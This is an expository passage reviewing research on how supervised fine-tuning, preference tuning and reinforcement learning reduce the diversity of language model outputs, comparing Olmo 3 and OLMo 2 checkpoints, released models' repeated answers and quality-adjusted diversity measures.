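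Researchers dispute how much users lose from this. A 2025 result by Gölz and colleagues concerns users who disagree. For them, the ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility that RLHF achieves can grow exponentially with a parameter that sets how sharply people's choices follow their utilities. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, discusses this result. It analyses RLHF with limits on the size of the reward and describes it in the subtitle as "a decent utilitarian aligner". But average utility is linear in the policy's probabilities, so a policy can always maximise it by giving only one answer per prompt.

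## Comparing the same model before and after each training stage

Reward errors and sampling noise can both make a model's answers more alike, but most models go through supervised fine-tuning before they are trained on any reward. To measure what each stage contributes, researchers compare checkpoints, which are copies of one model saved at different points in training. They sample many outputs from each checkpoint for the same prompts, and attribute a change in diversity between two checkpoints to the stage between them.

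### The first comparisons

Kirk and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's pretrained LLaMA 7B by imitation, then trained it further with RLHF. On summaries of Reddit posts, RLHF made the 16 outputs for each post much less varied, as measured by both wording and mean embedding distance. There was no meaningful difference on a third measure, which uses a natural language inference (NLI) classifier to judge whether sentences from one output imply or contradict sentences from another. Summaries of different posts also became more alike, but by much less.

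The researchers also tried best-of-16 sampling, in which the SFT model writes 16 summaries and the reward model picks one. Across posts, the chosen summaries were at least as varied as ordinary SFT outputs, measured by wording and embedding distance. The reward model's preferences alone therefore don't explain why RLHF made summaries of different posts more alike. Raising the KL penalty lowered the diversity of summaries of the same post, even though a higher penalty moves the target distribution closer to the more varied SFT model. Yue and colleagues saw a similar effect on pass@128 in mathematics.

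On general instructions, Kirk and colleagues found no meaningful difference in diversity between SFT and RLHF. They suspected their measures were the reason, since these suit short outputs and RLHF models write longer answers. Another possible reason is that the instruction model was already too narrow after SFT for RLHF to remove much diversity. It had been trained to imitate text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model that had itself been through RLHF, whereas the summarisation model imitated summaries written by people. Kirk and colleagues didn't measure the pretrained model's diversity, so their results can't show whether this explanation is right.

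In *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (2024), O'Mahony and colleagues followed a series of models through each step of a typical training pipeline. They found that SFT and reward-based tuning have different effects on the diversity of next-token predictions and of whole outputs.

A model can have varied token choices but little variety in meaning, or the reverse. Suppose a model picks one of sixteen plots with the first token of a 100-token story, and that choice fixes the other 99 tokens. Another model might choose between two synonyms at every step but always tell the same story. The second model would score higher on a measure of token choices, even though the first tells more varied stories.

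### Three training lines from one base model

The fullest comparison is the one by Karouzos and colleagues, who studied 13 checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. They took 16 outputs per prompt on 15 tasks, including summarisation, mathematics, code, story writing and questions about contested values. The checkpoints belong to three lines of training that start from the same base model:

- Think models write out their reasoning before they answer. Their SFT examples came from two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The researchers discarded the reasoning and compared only the final answers.
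- Instruct models answer directly. Their SFT examples came from a wider range of sources, including several versions of GPT.
- RL-Zero models skip SFT and DPO and go straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's mean embedding distance, averaged over the tasks.

| Line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left at the end |
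|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7% | 93% |

The average Vendi score, which estimates how many of 16 outputs are effectively distinct, fell from about 3.4 to about 1.8. Stories started higher, at 6.9, and fell to about 2.6 in both the Think and Instruct lines. The stories also became much better, with a judge model preferring them to the base model's more than 97% of the time.

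The Think line's lexical diversity on stories, measured by expectation-adjusted distinct n-grams, rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while its mean embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the trained models use varied language to express much the same content. Part of the rise in lexical diversity may simply reflect less repetition, since base models often get stuck repeating phrases, which lowers the count of distinct n-grams. Measured by wording alone, post-training would have appeared to make the stories more varied.

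Reinforcement learning had large effects on some individual tasks that the averages in the table don't show. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it reduced the Instruct line's diversity by an amount equal to 37% of the base model's. But in the Think line, diversity rose slightly on most tasks during reinforcement learning.

### What reinforcement learning alone did

The RL-Zero result shows that training on a scalar reward doesn't have to reduce diversity much. These models had no KL penalty to hold them near the base model, and they still kept 93% of its diversity on average. Two versions trained for more steps were about as varied as the shorter runs, or more varied, on the summarisation, instruction, story and values tasks.

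However, the RL-Zero models also improved much less than Instruct and Think. They solved between 50% and 61% of the GSM8K problems, compared with 56% for the base model, 80% for Instruct and 93% for Think. Their stories only tied with the base model's. A policy that has hardly changed will keep most of its variety whatever the reward, so these runs can't show how much diversity would survive if reinforcement learning alone made a model as good as Instruct or Think.

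Karouzos and colleagues also suggest that more specific rewards narrow a model more. The version trained to follow formatting instructions kept 99% of the base model's diversity, and the version trained on code kept 88%. The 99% average depends heavily on one task, predicting a program's output, where diversity doubled. More variety is no advantage there, since only one prediction can be right. Without that task, the average is about 93%.

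### The examples or the reasoning?

The Think line lost far more diversity at SFT than the Instruct line. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this to the training examples, because the Think examples came from two related teachers, which cover a narrower range of answers than the many sources used for Instruct. But only the Think models reason before they answer, which may also contribute to the difference.

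The Instruct line started its SFT from the Think model after SFT, not from the base model. That Think model had already lost 62% of its diversity, and the Instruct line's own SFT then reduced the loss to 38%. The table's −38% therefore combines a large fall and a partial recovery. Both happened during imitation training, so training on examples can increase a model's diversity as well as reduce it.

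To test the role of the format, the researchers filled in an empty reasoning section so that the Think models would answer without reasoning. The next table gives the mean embedding distance on six tasks after SFT. The first three are summarisation tasks, TruthfulQA asks about common misconceptions, and PRISM contains questions on which people's values differ.

| Task | Base | Think after SFT | Think after SFT, reasoning suppressed | Instruct after SFT |
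|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR | 0.353 | 0.168 | 0.293 | 0.268 |
| CNN/DailyMail | 0.279 | 0.083 | 0.249 | 0.223 |
| XSum | 0.451 | 0.090 | 0.202 | 0.282 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.353 | 0.119 | 0.106 | 0.327 |
| WritingPrompts (stories) | 0.540 | 0.240 | 0.266 | 0.276 |
| PRISM | 0.408 | 0.100 | 0.114 | 0.141 |

Karouzos and colleagues conclude that suppressing the reasoning does not restore diversity on any task. Their figures support this for the twelve tasks other than summarisation, where the finished Think model's average diversity is 0.118 with or without reasoning. On the three summarisation tasks, however, suppressing the reasoning roughly doubles the average, from 0.115 to 0.237. Quality also fell sharply, by 48% on CNN/DailyMail according to the researchers, so some of the added diversity may come from poor summaries that differ from one another.

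On two of the summarisation tasks, TL;DR and CNN/DailyMail, the format could account for the whole difference between the Think and Instruct lines. The Think model was never trained on the broader examples, yet without reasoning it is more varied than the Instruct model on both tasks. TruthfulQA is better evidence for the effect of the examples, because suppressing the reasoning changes little there, while the second round of SFT restores almost all of the base model's diversity.

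Neither change added much diversity in story writing or in answers to questions about values, the tasks with the most room for different good answers. With broader examples, stories had about half of the base model's diversity, and answers to questions about values had about a third.

### Three measurements of OLMo 2

Three studies have examined OLMo 2, an earlier family from the same developers, stage by stage. Its post-training also used SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, according to the developers' report, *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025).

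Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured the branching factor, which is the effective number of choices a model has for each next token. For outputs of $N$ tokens it is

$$B = \exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{N}\,H(y_1,\dots,y_N \mid x)\Big),$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the whole output. On a story-writing task, SFT lowered the branching factor of the 7-billion-parameter model by 42.3% and DPO lowered it by 20.5%. In the 13-billion-parameter model the order reversed, with 14.9% for SFT and 25.6% for DPO. Both sizes used the same mixture of SFT examples, so the choice of examples can't explain why SFT had such different effects on them.

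Yang and colleagues also examined checkpoints from another group of developers. SFT reduced the branching factor from 4.05 to 2.35. DPO then reduced it to 2.17, as did PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF. This second drop compounds because it applies at every token. Over 100 tokens, 2.35 choices per token allow about 2,900 times as many effectively distinct texts as 2.17 do. SFT still accounts for 87% of the total fall in entropy per token. A version of DPO that repeatedly collects new comparisons of the model's latest outputs avoided part of the second drop.

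Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng (2026), in *I've Seen How This Goes*, took a different approach to the 7-billion-parameter model. They gave ten answers to the same prompt to a separate language model, one after another, and measured how well it could predict the last answer after reading the others. If the answers are alike, the last one is easy to predict. Their score is

$$D = C \times a_n,$$

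where $a_n$ is the surprise of the last answer in bits per byte. The factor $C$ is lower for answers that are implausible on their own, which keeps random text from scoring as highly varied.

| Prompts | Base | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval (general instructions) | 0.481 | 0.329 | 0.286 | 0.281 |
| NoveltyBench (prompts with many possible answers) | 0.481 | 0.369 | 0.312 | 0.303 |

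SFT accounts for about three quarters of the total fall in the score on the first set and just under two thirds on the second. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards contributes almost nothing. The score can also fall because individual answers are plainer and easier to predict, so it doesn't measure only how similar the answers are to each other.

Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, reached a different conclusion about the same 7-billion-parameter model and its predecessor. They used 53 writing prompts from Reddit, each with at least 50 stories by human writers, and sampled 50 stories per prompt from each model. Base models often respond to such prompts with something other than a story, so the researchers supplied the first 20 tokens of a human story each time. They found that SFT and DPO both reduced diversity, with DPO reducing it most, and that reinforcement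 learning had little effect.

The evidence against DPO comes mainly from two measures that compare the model's stories with the human ones. One of them, recall, is the share of human stories that fall within the region of embedding space that the model's stories cover. Recall can drop because the model's stories have become more alike or because they have moved away from what people write. A model that wrote fifty different plots in a style no human uses could have very low recall. Peeperkorn and colleagues also calculated recall over all prompts together, whereas Khoriaty and colleagues compared answers to one prompt at a time.

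The prompt format also affects diversity. Chat models are designed for prompts with special markers around the user's message. Peeperkorn and colleagues found that a trained model's stories were usually even less varied with these markers than with a plain request to continue a text. Yang and colleagues and Khoriaty and colleagues both used the markers for the trained checkpoints but not for the base model, so some of the drop in diversity they attribute to SFT may come from the change of format.

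A related experiment by Yang and colleagues suggests why a few tokens can have such an effect. They generated text with a base model, but had a smaller chat model supply one word whenever the base model's next-word prediction was uncertain. Most of these words came early in the answer, and the base model's branching factor then fell. They hypothesise that post-training mostly steers a model towards stock openings, such as "Sure", after which the base model's continuations are already predictable. If so, some of the base model's variety survives training, but the openings that lead to it have become less likely.

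### Why the order of the stages matters

A training stage can appear not to reduce diversity because an earlier stage has already caused the same loss. Suppose SFT alone would reduce diversity from 100 to 40, DPO alone would do the same, and neither can reduce it below 40. Comparing the model before and after each stage would then show a drop of 60 at whichever stage comes first and no drop at the other.

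The Olmo 3 results fit this pattern fairly well. Before DPO, the Think line had 38% of its diversity left and the Instruct line had 62%. DPO removed 4 points from the Think line and 23 from the Instruct line, and the two finished within a few points of each other. Karouzos and colleagues interpret this as a floor that both lines reach, with the training examples determining how early they reach it. But the Instruct line also had different DPO data, with about 260,000 pairs instead of 200,000, including multi-turn conversations and pairs that a GPT model had judged. Starting DPO from both SFT checkpoints and the base model, with identical pairs, would show how much the diversity loss depends on the starting point.

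RL-Zero provides part of such a test for reinforcement learning. The average change was −7% when reinforcement learning started from the base model, −5% when it followed Instruct's earlier stages, and +4% when it followed Think's earlier stages. These effects are all small, although each run used different prompts and rewards.

To separate the effect of the examples from that of the method, an experiment must change the examples and keep everything else the same. *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (Schaffelder and Gatt, 2025) varied the number of sources of AI-written training data and found that fine-tuning on data from diverse sources can reduce the loss of variety. This supports the explanation that Karouzos and colleagues give for the Think line, although the same examples did much less harm in a different model, the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2.

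### Losses without a reward

Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026), in *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, tested imitation on its own. Some of the models they fine-tuned had only been pretrained, so earlier preference tuning could not have affected the results, and variety still narrowed. *Assessing Diversity Collapse in Reasoning* (Dang et al., 2025) similarly reports that pass@k falls during supervised fine-tuning and does not recover with reinforcement learning.

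Even ideal SFT makes a model only as varied as its training examples, and there are few examples for any one prompt. If the training set contains only one story for a prompt about rain, the loss on that prompt is lowest when the model gives that story a probability of 1, even if the base model could have written many other good ones. Klypa and Cherednichenko attribute the narrowing to training on small, curated datasets, which makes the model neglect patterns that are rare in the examples and forget some of what it learned in pretraining.

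Scalar rewards may still have contributed to these losses indirectly, through the training examples. DeepSeek-R1, one of the two teachers for the Think line, was itself trained with reinforcement learning. If that training made its answers more alike, a student that imitates them would also give less varied answers, even though it never received a reward. Kirk and colleagues' summarisation experiment avoids this problem because people wrote the examples. Its large drop in diversity after SFT came from the RLHF stage, which used a reward.

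DPO also trains on a scalar reward, so its effect on the Instruct line is further evidence that scalar rewards reduce diversity. Stopping after SFT would have left that line with 62% of the base model's diversity instead of 34%. Stopping the Think line after SFT would have made no difference on average, since it had 38% left both at that point and after all three stages.

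## What released models show

The stage comparisons depended on developers who publish their checkpoints. Most companies release only the finished model, so outsiders can measure how repetitive it is but have to infer which training stage caused the repetition. The post that drew attention to the subject in 2022 attributed it to the wrong stage.

### The model that kept answering 97

In *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), a pseudonymous researcher called Janus described the behaviour of text-davinci-002, a model OpenAI had tuned to follow instructions. When Janus repeatedly asked "are bugs real?" at temperature 1, the model gave almost the same reply each time, saying that the question had no single answer. Many tokens in these replies had probabilities above 99%. When Janus edited the middle of a reply, the model usually still reached the same ending. When asked for a random integer between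 0 and 100, it gave 97 the highest probability, while the pretrained model davinci spread its probability fairly evenly.

Raising the temperature didn't help. At 1.4 the replies hardly changed, and at 1.9 they soon turned into nonsense. A temperature high enough to make the most likely token much less likely also makes nonsensical tokens more likely. Suppose that at temperature 1 one token has almost all the probability and 50,000 nonsensical tokens have $10^{-10}$ each. The combined probability of the nonsensical tokens is then 0.0005%, and it rises to about 0.4% at 1.4 and about 21% at 1.9.

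Janus blamed RLHF, including in the post's original title. Several sources later told Janus that OpenAI had not used RLHF for this model. OpenAI had instead fine-tuned it on highly rated samples, according to *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, a reply from researchers at Conjecture, where Janus had done the work. The researchers tested text-davinci-003, which OpenAI did train with RLHF, and found no preference for 97. Across four prompts, the pretrained model's entropy was not consistently higher than that of the tuned models. Readers pointed out that davinci was the wrong baseline, because OpenAI had built both tuned models from code-davinci-002.

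The reply shows that Janus had the wrong explanation for text-davinci-002, but it doesn't rule out that RLHF reduces diversity. Its measurements covered the probabilities of a single number, and one reader objected that a model can vary its words and still end every story with a wedding party. The same reader found text-davinci-003's poems much less varied than text-davinci-002's. Text-davinci-002's training also involved scores. If people rate outputs and a developer trains only on the best, the ratings determine what the model imitates, even though no algorithm optimizes for a reward.

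### Repetition within and between models

In the best-known survey, *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) took 100 open-ended requests based on real users' chats and sampled 50 responses to each request from each of more than 70 models. They report results for 25 of the models in detail. In 79% of the combinations of model and request, the model's responses had an average cosine similarity above 0.8. Responses from different models had average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82. Two models in the Qwen family wrote the same motto for a self-help page, word for word.

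Those similarities are hard to interpret without knowing how similar two different answers to the same request would be. As a baseline, Jiang and colleagues gave only the similarity of randomly paired responses, 0.1 to 0.2, which is low mostly because the texts are on different subjects. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed responses from 43 of the models. Pairs that answered the same request with different ideas had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8. Jiang and colleagues had reported that 61% of all pairs exceeded 0.8, using a sampling method meant to increase variety. So the models do repeat ideas, but much less than similarities above 0.8 suggest.

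One of the survey's examples was a request for a metaphor about time, and the responses appeared to form two clusters, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". When Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label the ideas in the original responses, rivers appeared in 90.2% and weaving in 3.3%, so the responses were more concentrated than two equal clusters would be. However, time was one of the least varied of the twelve topics they tested, and people have compared time to a river since antiquity. Neither study includes human answers for comparison. Schaeffer and colleagues collected a few, but left them out because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

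In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) avoided embeddings by asking models for single words. He gave 105 models 96 requests, such as "Name a tree", usually eight times each. "Oak" made up 95% of the trees named, and in 28 categories one answer accounted for at least 80% of responses. When asked to pick a word, the models chose "serendipity" 46% of the time.

Parikh could compare the models with people on 20 of the categories, using the first answers participants gave in an earlier psychological study. The most common answer had an average share of 69% among models and 36% among people. When only each model's most frequent answer was counted, to remove the effect of repetition within a model, the models had 2.2 effective choices per category and the people had 8.9, across the 14 categories with full human data. The comparison isn't exact, because the participants were American undergraduates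 around 2004 who listed many examples, but a broader population would probably have given more varied answers.

### Stories and facts

*Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (Thennal D K and Hatzel, 2026) compares ten models with human authors on 44 prompts from a Reddit writing forum, using two human stories per prompt and two from each model. Each comparison took one story as a reference and judged which of two others had the more similar narrative. Human judges made 100 of these comparisons. For the full set, GPT-5 extracted each story's themes, actions and outcomes, and the researchers compared embeddings of these to reduce the influence of writing style.

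When the reference story came from a model, a human story was closer to it than a model story was in only 9% to 17% of comparisons. When the reference was human, the other human story was closer in 31%, so even human stories tended to resemble a model's story more than each other. A single model might look repetitive beside human stories simply because two human stories normally have different authors, but that doesn't explain why stories from different models were so alike.

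The researchers then showed each model the stories already written for the same prompt, including those by other models in its group, and asked for one as different as possible. The stories remained much closer to each other than to human stories. The researchers also tested the effect of temperature, but only on Olmo 3 checkpoints and only up to 1.0. Raising it from 0.2 to 1.0 made a clear difference only for a checkpoint that had been through SFT but not preference tuning.

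Factual answers show a similar gap. Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, asked 27 models about 155 topics in 200 ways each, split the responses into about 70 million claims, and grouped claims with the same meaning. They measured variety as the effective number of distinct claims, calculated as the exponential of the entropy. Every model's answers were less varied than the top 40 pages of a Google search. GPT-5, the most varied model, scored at least 18.7% below the search results, according to the University of Copenhagen's *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026).

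Forty web pages also have many authors, and a user who wants one accurate answer may not need forty versions of it. Wright and colleagues found that the variety of facts models mention had increased over three years in most model families, that smaller models were more varied than larger ones, and that giving a model search results generally increased variety.

### What happens when the favourite answer is banned

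Uniform random choice is a clearer test because the correct distribution is known. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* also reports that GPT-4o, when asked for a random integer from 1 to 100, gave 42 in 78% of calls. When told not to pick 42, it gave 37 in 52% of calls.

With words, too, a ban changes a model's most common answer without making the model choose evenly among the remaining answers. In *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, a study of 44,782 stories from 20 models, banning names mostly led the models to repeat new ones. When Parikh asked 44 models for an unusual fruit, 44% of the answers were durian.

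The study of random choices also compared pretrained models with their tuned versions. It measured error by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the intended and actual probabilities. Tuning raised the average error from 0.19 to 0.34 for a Llama model, 0.20 to 0.54 for a Qwen model and 0.20 to 0.45 for a Mistral model. Mistral's public description of the model mentions SFT but no RLHF, so the Mistral model is a second case, after text-davinci-002, in which the problem appeared without RLHF.

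### Elias in the lighthouse

Researchers have traced one repeated pattern into a model's training data. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) asked four models from different developers to write a story, giving each model five plainly worded prompts 1,000 times each. Of the 20,000 stories, 51% mentioned a lighthouse and 27% used the name Elias. In total, 88.3% contained at least one of 11 such words.

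One of the four models is from the Olmo 3 family, whose training data is public, so Hamilton and Mimno could search it for the source. The table gives occurrences per million words.

| Word | Stories by the four models | Published novels | Fiction in web pretraining data | Fiction in post-training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elias | 2,428 | 2.7 | 4.0 | 52.7 |
| Elara | 1,221 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 108 |
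| lighthouse | 3,005 | 5.5 | 4.6 | 10.1 |

Of the 78,958 stories in the post-training data, the 3,053 mentioned earlier contain at least one of the 11 words. Hamilton and Mimno are more cautious about calling them the source than *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* is. These stories are under 4% of the total, so imitating the data in proportion would not produce a model that writes such stories most of the time. Elara is also twice as common as Elias in the post-training fiction but half as common in the models' stories, so frequency in the data doesn't predict which name the models use more.

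A reward could account for the difference. If the reference model wrote these stories 3.9% of the time, in line with the data, the target distribution would have to multiply the odds by about 190 to raise that share to 88.3%. At $\beta = 0.1$, this requires the reward for these stories to be 0.52 higher than for others, which corresponds to raters choosing such a story over another 63% of the time.

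The data give this explanation some support. The share of stories containing one of the words was 3.0% in the SFT data, 8.0% in the DPO data and 10.9% in the reinforcement learning data. For DPO, however, Hamilton and Mimno counted only the preferred story in each pair. DPO favours lighthouses only if they are more common in the preferred stories than in the rejected ones, which these counts can't show. Hamilton and Mimno suggest that post-training may favour stories without adult content or copyrighted characters, both common in the rest of the data, but they did not test this. Retraining the model without the 3,053 stories would show how much they matter.

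### Why models from different companies agree

Reward errors and sampling noise could make each model repetitive without making different models agree. If every company's training settled at random on one of ten equally good answers, two models would agree 10% of the time. Released models do rarely agree on some questions. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (Huang and Diggans, 2026) tested nine open-weight models on questions about air travel, restaurants and consumer products. Each model had stable favourites, but these differed widely between models. When asked for a random integer, five other model families favoured 73, 47, 53, 42 and 1.

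When models agree, the cause could be a tendency shared by many rewards. For example, if raters everywhere prefer familiar text, reward models trained separately would favour the same answers. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 responses and found that reward models matched the ratings less well among responses of similar quality. Correlations usually fall when the range of quality is narrower, so part of this drop is to be expected. The result also doesn't show that different reward models make the same errors, which they would have to do to explain agreement between different companies' models.

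*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) offers more direct evidence by comparing Olmo 3 with Tülu 3, which started from a different pretrained model. The embedding distance between their outputs fell with preference tuning, from 0.252 after SFT to 0.172 after DPO, and then to 0.164 after reinforcement learning. But the Allen Institute for AI developed both models, so similar preference data could have caused this drop without any bias common to all raters.

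Pretraining data is another possible cause, since every company trains on much of the same web. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, fine-tuned a pretrained Llama model on 950 general examples and 30 metaphors, none of them about the five topics they tested. They used no reward, yet the model had a clear favourite metaphor for four of the topics. When they added one example that compared time to a sandwich, a river remained the favourite, appearing in 48% of the metaphors for time. They conclude that fine-tuning can amplify shared ideas but not introduce them. Their results limit this claim, because five to seven copies of an implausible metaphor were enough to teach it to the model.

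Parikh's results also point to pretraining. He listed the most common answers in each category and checked which one the pretrained models assigned the highest probability. That answer was the overall favourite in 56% to 68% of categories, against 17% by chance. Word frequency doesn't explain this, because the favourite had the highest word frequency of the models' answers in only 14 of the 96 categories.

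Shared teacher models explain some cases better than rewards do. The pretrained version of a 32-billion-parameter Olmo model never picked "serendipity" in 199 valid answers. After SFT it gave the word 14% of the time, and this fell to 7% after DPO and 2% after reinforcement learning. Parikh found "serendipity" in 395 of 2.15 million SFT examples. In the tool-use examples, a simulated random-word tool returned it more often than any other word. An answer that spreads through AI-written examples can reach models whose developers use quite different rewards. *How Language Models Learn Taste* (2026) cites other work in which models inherited traits from the models that wrote their training data.

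Chat templates, the markers that separate a user's message from the reply, may also contribute. Text-davinci-002 chose numbers more evenly when Janus's prompt imitated a Python session, but much less so when the same code appeared in a chat. Companies use different markers, so no single template can explain the agreement among their models. But every template sets up a reply from an assistant, and training on web text may lead all the models to predict similar replies. Fortier and colleagues made pretrained models converge by prompting alone.

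These causes can act together, and a survey of finished models can't separate them. Two DeepSeek releases show how much repetition can change after pretraining. V3-0324 and V3.2 descend from the same pretrained model, but in Parikh's tests V3-0324 gave the same answer all eight times in 35 categories, while V3.2 did so in only 7. V3.2 had gone through further training and a new reinforcement learning recipe, so more training on rewards does not always make a model more repetitive.

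## How much of the loss is the removal of bad answers

Most of the measurements so far included every output, good or bad. If a model's bad outputs are varied, training that removes them lowers its diversity even if it keeps every good answer. The example at the start, with ninety different good outputs and a single bad one, assumed that bad outputs are alike. If they are, removing them does not reduce diversity, and the whole drop comes from losing good answers.

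### Do wrong answers agree or scatter?

Majority voting, a common way to raise a model's accuracy, relies on errors being spread across many different answers. It samples many solutions to one problem and returns the most common final answer. If 40% of attempts reach the right number and the errors are spread over dozens of other numbers, it returns the right number, but if half the attempts make the same mistake, it returns that mistake.

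Karouzos and colleagues tried voting with 16 samples per problem. On the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, voting raised the Olmo 3 base model's accuracy from 56% with one answer to 80%. Its errors must have been scattered across different wrong answers, as slips in arithmetic can be. On TruthfulQA, voting made every model less accurate. The base model fell from 10.0% to 8.6% and the finished Think model from 8.6% to 6.9%. TruthfulQA's questions invite common misconceptions, which lead many attempts to the same wrong answer.

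Bad responses to open-ended prompts can be varied, such as off-topic text from a base model, or repetitive, such as a stock reply.

### Tasks on which good answers differ

Whether good answers should differ at all depends on the request. *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2025) sorts requests into eight types by what a user would count as a meaningfully different answer. The last column of the table shows what each type implies for good answers.

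| Type of request | Example | What counts as different | Do good answers differ? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One right answer | The largest Spanish-speaking country | Nothing | No |
| Many right answers | Any Spanish-speaking country | Another correct answer | Yes |
| Random choice | Roll an imaginary die | Another option | Yes |
| Problem with one solution | How many divisors does 196 have? | Another method | Only in method |
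| Design problem | A comfortable room that uses little energy | Another solution | Yes |
| Encyclopedia question | Why is Isaac Newton famous? | Another factual perspective | In emphasis, not in the facts |
| Creative writing | A riddle | Other creative elements, such as plot or tone | Yes |
| Advice or opinion | A Mother's Day gift | Another view | Yes |

The opening example assumes that good answers differ and bad answers are alike. The first part is often right, since good answers differ in substance for five of the eight types. The table doesn't show whether bad answers are alike.

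Ignoring these distinctions can lead to wrong answers. When Jain and colleagues used general methods to get varied answers, such as asking for a different one, models gave about two different answers in five tries to questions with only one right answer, so at least one of the two had to be wrong. The same methods failed to produce different approaches to mathematics problems. When the prompt named the kind of difference wanted, three commercial models gave a single answer to the factual questions, and the models found two or three approaches to the mathematics problems.

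The researchers also asked 22 people to judge 105 pairs of answers as the same or different. Judge models given the criterion for each type of request had correlations of 0.90 to 0.94 with the majority judgment, compared with 0.78 for embeddings and 0.63 for vocabulary. For creative writing, however, embeddings reached 0.79, higher than two of the three judge models, although this result comes from only 15 pairs, and people agreed with each other least on that type.

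### Variety among correct answers

For six tasks with automatic checks, Karouzos and colleagues separated the loss into two parts. They calculated the mean embedding distance between all 16 outputs, $D_a$, and between the correct outputs only, $D_c$, using problems with at least two correct outputs. The share of the loss that remains when wrong outputs are left out is

$$\frac{D_c^{\text{base}} - D_c^{\text{tuned}}}{D_a^{\text{base}} - D_a^{\text{tuned}}}.$$

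This share is the narrowing among correct answers. The rest comes from the removal of wrong ones.

In the paper's text, the share is 83% on IFEval, a set of instructions with checkable format requirements, and 57% to 64% on mathematics. On two sets of short programming tasks, it is 38% for MBPP and less than 10% for HumanEval. Shares calculated from the paper's averages for each model don't quite match these figures. The table uses the averages for the finished Instruct model.

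| Task | Base, all outputs | Base, correct only | Instruct, all outputs | Instruct, correct only | Share from these averages | Share in the paper's text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 0.349 | 0.333 | 0.154 | 0.155 | 91% | 83% |
| GSM8K | 0.172 | 0.135 | 0.078 | 0.074 | 65% | 57–64% |
| Algebra | 0.146 | 0.119 | 0.057 | 0.057 | 70% | 57–64% |
| Geometry | 0.198 | 0.145 | 0.101 | 0.087 | 60% | 57–64% |
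| MBPP | 0.291 | 0.196 | 0.069 | 0.058 | 62% | 38% |
| HumanEval | 0.411 | 0.123 | 0.093 | 0.091 | 10% | under 10% |

For the finished Think model, the same calculation gives 95% on IFEval, 70% to 71% on mathematics and 65% on MBPP. The only large disagreement with the text is on MBPP, where 38% may be the share due to removed errors, since 62% and 38% add up to 100%. A measure of program structure also suggests that correct MBPP solutions became considerably less varied. It compares fragments of the programs' syntax trees and ranges from 0 for programs built from the same fragments to 1 for programs with none in common. Among correct MBPP programs, it fell from 0.93 for the base model to 0.69 for Instruct and 0.59 for Think. On HumanEval, it was 0.59 for both the base model and Instruct, and 0.53 for Think.

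On all six tasks, the base model's correct outputs were more alike than its outputs in general, the reverse of the opening example. The gap was smallest on IFEval, probably because an answer there must meet a format requirement but can otherwise contain almost anything. It was largest on HumanEval, where removing only the wrong programs would have eliminated most of the measured diversity.

The HumanEval share is also the least reliable. The base model solved only about 23 of the 164 problems (14%) in 16 attempts at each, so its figure for correct programs comes from at most 23 problems. These were presumably the easiest, with short solutions that leave little room for variety. The tuned models' figures cover nearly all the problems. Comparing the base and tuned models on the same 23 problems might show more narrowing.

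The base model's correct solutions on GSM8K already varied little, with a Vendi score of 1.7, and the tuned models' scores were lower. The method also can't be used on stories or questions about values, where a loss of good answers would matter most, because no automatic check separates right from wrong on those tasks.

### What voting gains from variety

Majority voting added 24 percentage points to the base model's accuracy on GSM8K but only 0.4 to the Think model's. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the smaller gain to the similarity of Think's correct answers, which means extra samples add little. A simpler explanation is that Think was already right 93% of the time, so there were few errors for voting to correct.

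The researchers' comparison is fairer on algebra, where the RL-Zero model trained on mathematics and the Think model with its reasoning suppressed were both right about 49% of the time. Voting added 15 points for RL-Zero and 7 for Think, and RL-Zero's correct solutions were twice as varied as Think's.

That variety can't have helped the vote directly, because two routes to the same number count as the same answer. The vote depends on how the errors are spread. As with pass@k, extra samples don't help a model that always solves the same half of the problems and repeats its mistakes on the others, whereas a model with an even chance on every problem and scattered errors would be right in nearly every vote. The algebra results fit this explanation. Think with its reasoning suppressed failed all 16 attempts on 32% of the problems, compared with 21% for RL-Zero.

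### Counting only usable outputs

Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, make the best case that worries about diversity loss are overstated. They argue that variety among unusable outputs has no value to users, so they count only the different outputs that are good enough to use. By that count, preference-tuned models are more diverse than base and SFT models.

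Their main test used 108 open-ended programming tasks. Each prompt described the form of the input but not what the program should compute. The researchers sampled 32 programs per prompt and ran them on a set of test inputs. A program was valid if it always returned a value without an error, and two programs counted as the same if they returned the same values on every input. The score was the number of different valid programs divided by 32.

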